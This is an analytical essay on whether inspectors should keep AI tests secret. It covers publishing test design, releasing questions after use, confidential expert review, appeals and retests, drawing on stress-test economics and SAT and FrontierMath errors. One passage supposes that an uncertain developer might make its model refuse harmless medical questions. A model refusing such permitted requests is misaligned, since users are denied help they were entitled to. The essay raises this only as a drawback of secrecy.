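### When a regulator should reveal its model

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams studied whether the Fed should keep its models secret. In their theory, banks will exploit the regulator's model if they know it, but secrecy may lead them to avoid useful investments for fear of failing the test.

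For example, a bank could earn $10 million from loans to small businesses that would also benefit the wider economy. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the secret model rates such loans as very risky, in which case it would fail the test and lose $100 million. The expected loss of $20 million exceeds the $10 million it could earn, so it doesn't lend. If the regulator revealed that the model rates the loans as safe, the bank would lend. But publishing the whole model would also reveal any dangerous assets that it wrongly rates as safe.

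Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can solve the problem of lost investment by keeping the model secret and making the test easier to pass. Some disclosure may still be better, for instance if banks are eager to take risks or if a shortage of capital does little damage. These conditions don't clearly describe the largest American banks, whose shortages of capital did enormous damage in 2008. The result therefore supports the banks' complaint that secrecy has drawbacks, but doesn't by itself justify publishing every equation.

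AI developers could become cautious in the same way. A company that doesn't know how a secret safety test scores medical advice might make its model refuse harmless medical questions.

Truong, Wang and colleagues review several other theories in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the inspector announces two possible scoring schemes and picks one at random, so the operator has to work on everything that either would reward. This can beat any fully announced scheme if the operator dislikes risk and knows better than the inspector which improvements it can make easily.

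Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can make a test less accurate if the inspector doesn't know what operators believe about the test. Bechavod and colleagues found that when people share what they have learned about a hidden scoring rule, some groups learn more than others. Secrecy may therefore favour large companies, which can learn from the scores of dozens of versions of a system while a small competitor has tested only one.

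### Public design, private content

Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design and keeping its content private. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content includes the questions, answer keys and scoring method.

Their main example is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software in a similar way, keeping the images secret but publishing its procedures and each product's error rates.

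This answers some of the objections to secret tests, because outsiders can judge whether a test measures the right thing and operators know what to work on. But Truong and colleagues also keep the scoring thresholds private, which suits a ranking better than a compliance test. An operator that could lose its licence needs to know the pass mark, as makers of lane-keeping systems do.

Publishing a test's design doesn't reveal mistakes in its questions either. Epoch AI had published FrontierMath's purpose, its instructions to the models, the code for running the test and a few sample problems. Outsiders couldn't tell from these that 42 per cent of the problems had errors. An inspector also needs some way to let other people check the questions.

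### Releasing tests after use

One way to find errors in a secret test is to publish the questions once the test is over. In 1981, after the makers of a preliminary version of the SAT began releasing questions and answers, a 17-year-old in Florida showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong. Expert reviewers had missed the mistake. The testing service raised about 240,000 scores.

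Once the inspector releases her questions, she can't reuse them, and operators may be able to use them to predict the next test. She also can't publish questions that contain hazardous information. Mistakes are discovered only after she has announced the results, so she has to be willing to correct them.

An inspector could limit the harm from secrecy by releasing a random sample of the test problems. If 42 per cent of the problems in a benchmark contain errors, a random sample of 12 will include about five flawed ones on average, enough for careful readers to doubt the rest. The sample has to be random because an inspector who chooses the problems will probably pick ones she has checked well.

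### A second body bound to secrecy

An inspector can also have outside experts check the questions under a confidentiality agreement before she uses them. This prevents unfair results rather than correcting them later, and it works for hazardous questions. She could give the experts a random sample of 50 of her 400 questions. If a third of all her answer keys were wrong, the sample would contain about 17 wrong ones.

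Every reviewer is another person who might leak the questions. If each of ten reviewers has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 per cent. Giving each of them a different part of the test would limit how much any one of them could leak. The public also has to trust the second body's independence, so the operator should not choose it, pay it directly or have a veto over what it sees.

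### A right of appeal

An operator that fails because of a faulty question needs a way to challenge the result. Before the Commission fines a provider under the EU's AI Act, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. A provider that failed a secret test would almost certainly ask to see the questions.

If the inspector shows the operator only the questions it failed, the operator can check them for mistakes, but the inspector can't use them again. An operator that failed 20 of 400 questions would learn a twentieth of the test, and repeated appeals would reveal more.

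She could instead show the disputed questions to an independent expert. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, challenges secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. An expert under a similar restriction couldn't ask the operator's engineers why their system gave a particular answer, which might be what the expert most needed to know.

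An inspector can retest a system with new secret questions without revealing anything about the first set, and this is fair to an operator who failed through bad luck. But if the inspector wrote both sets using the same mistaken method, an honest operator could fail twice. A retest also makes a bad system more likely to pass. A system with a 20 per cent chance of passing a single test has a 36 per cent chance of passing at least one of two.

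Appeals also tend to correct only the mistakes that hurt the operator, since an operator won't complain about a wrong answer key that helped it pass. Finding the other mistakes takes a reviewer who checks the whole test, including the questions nobody disputes.
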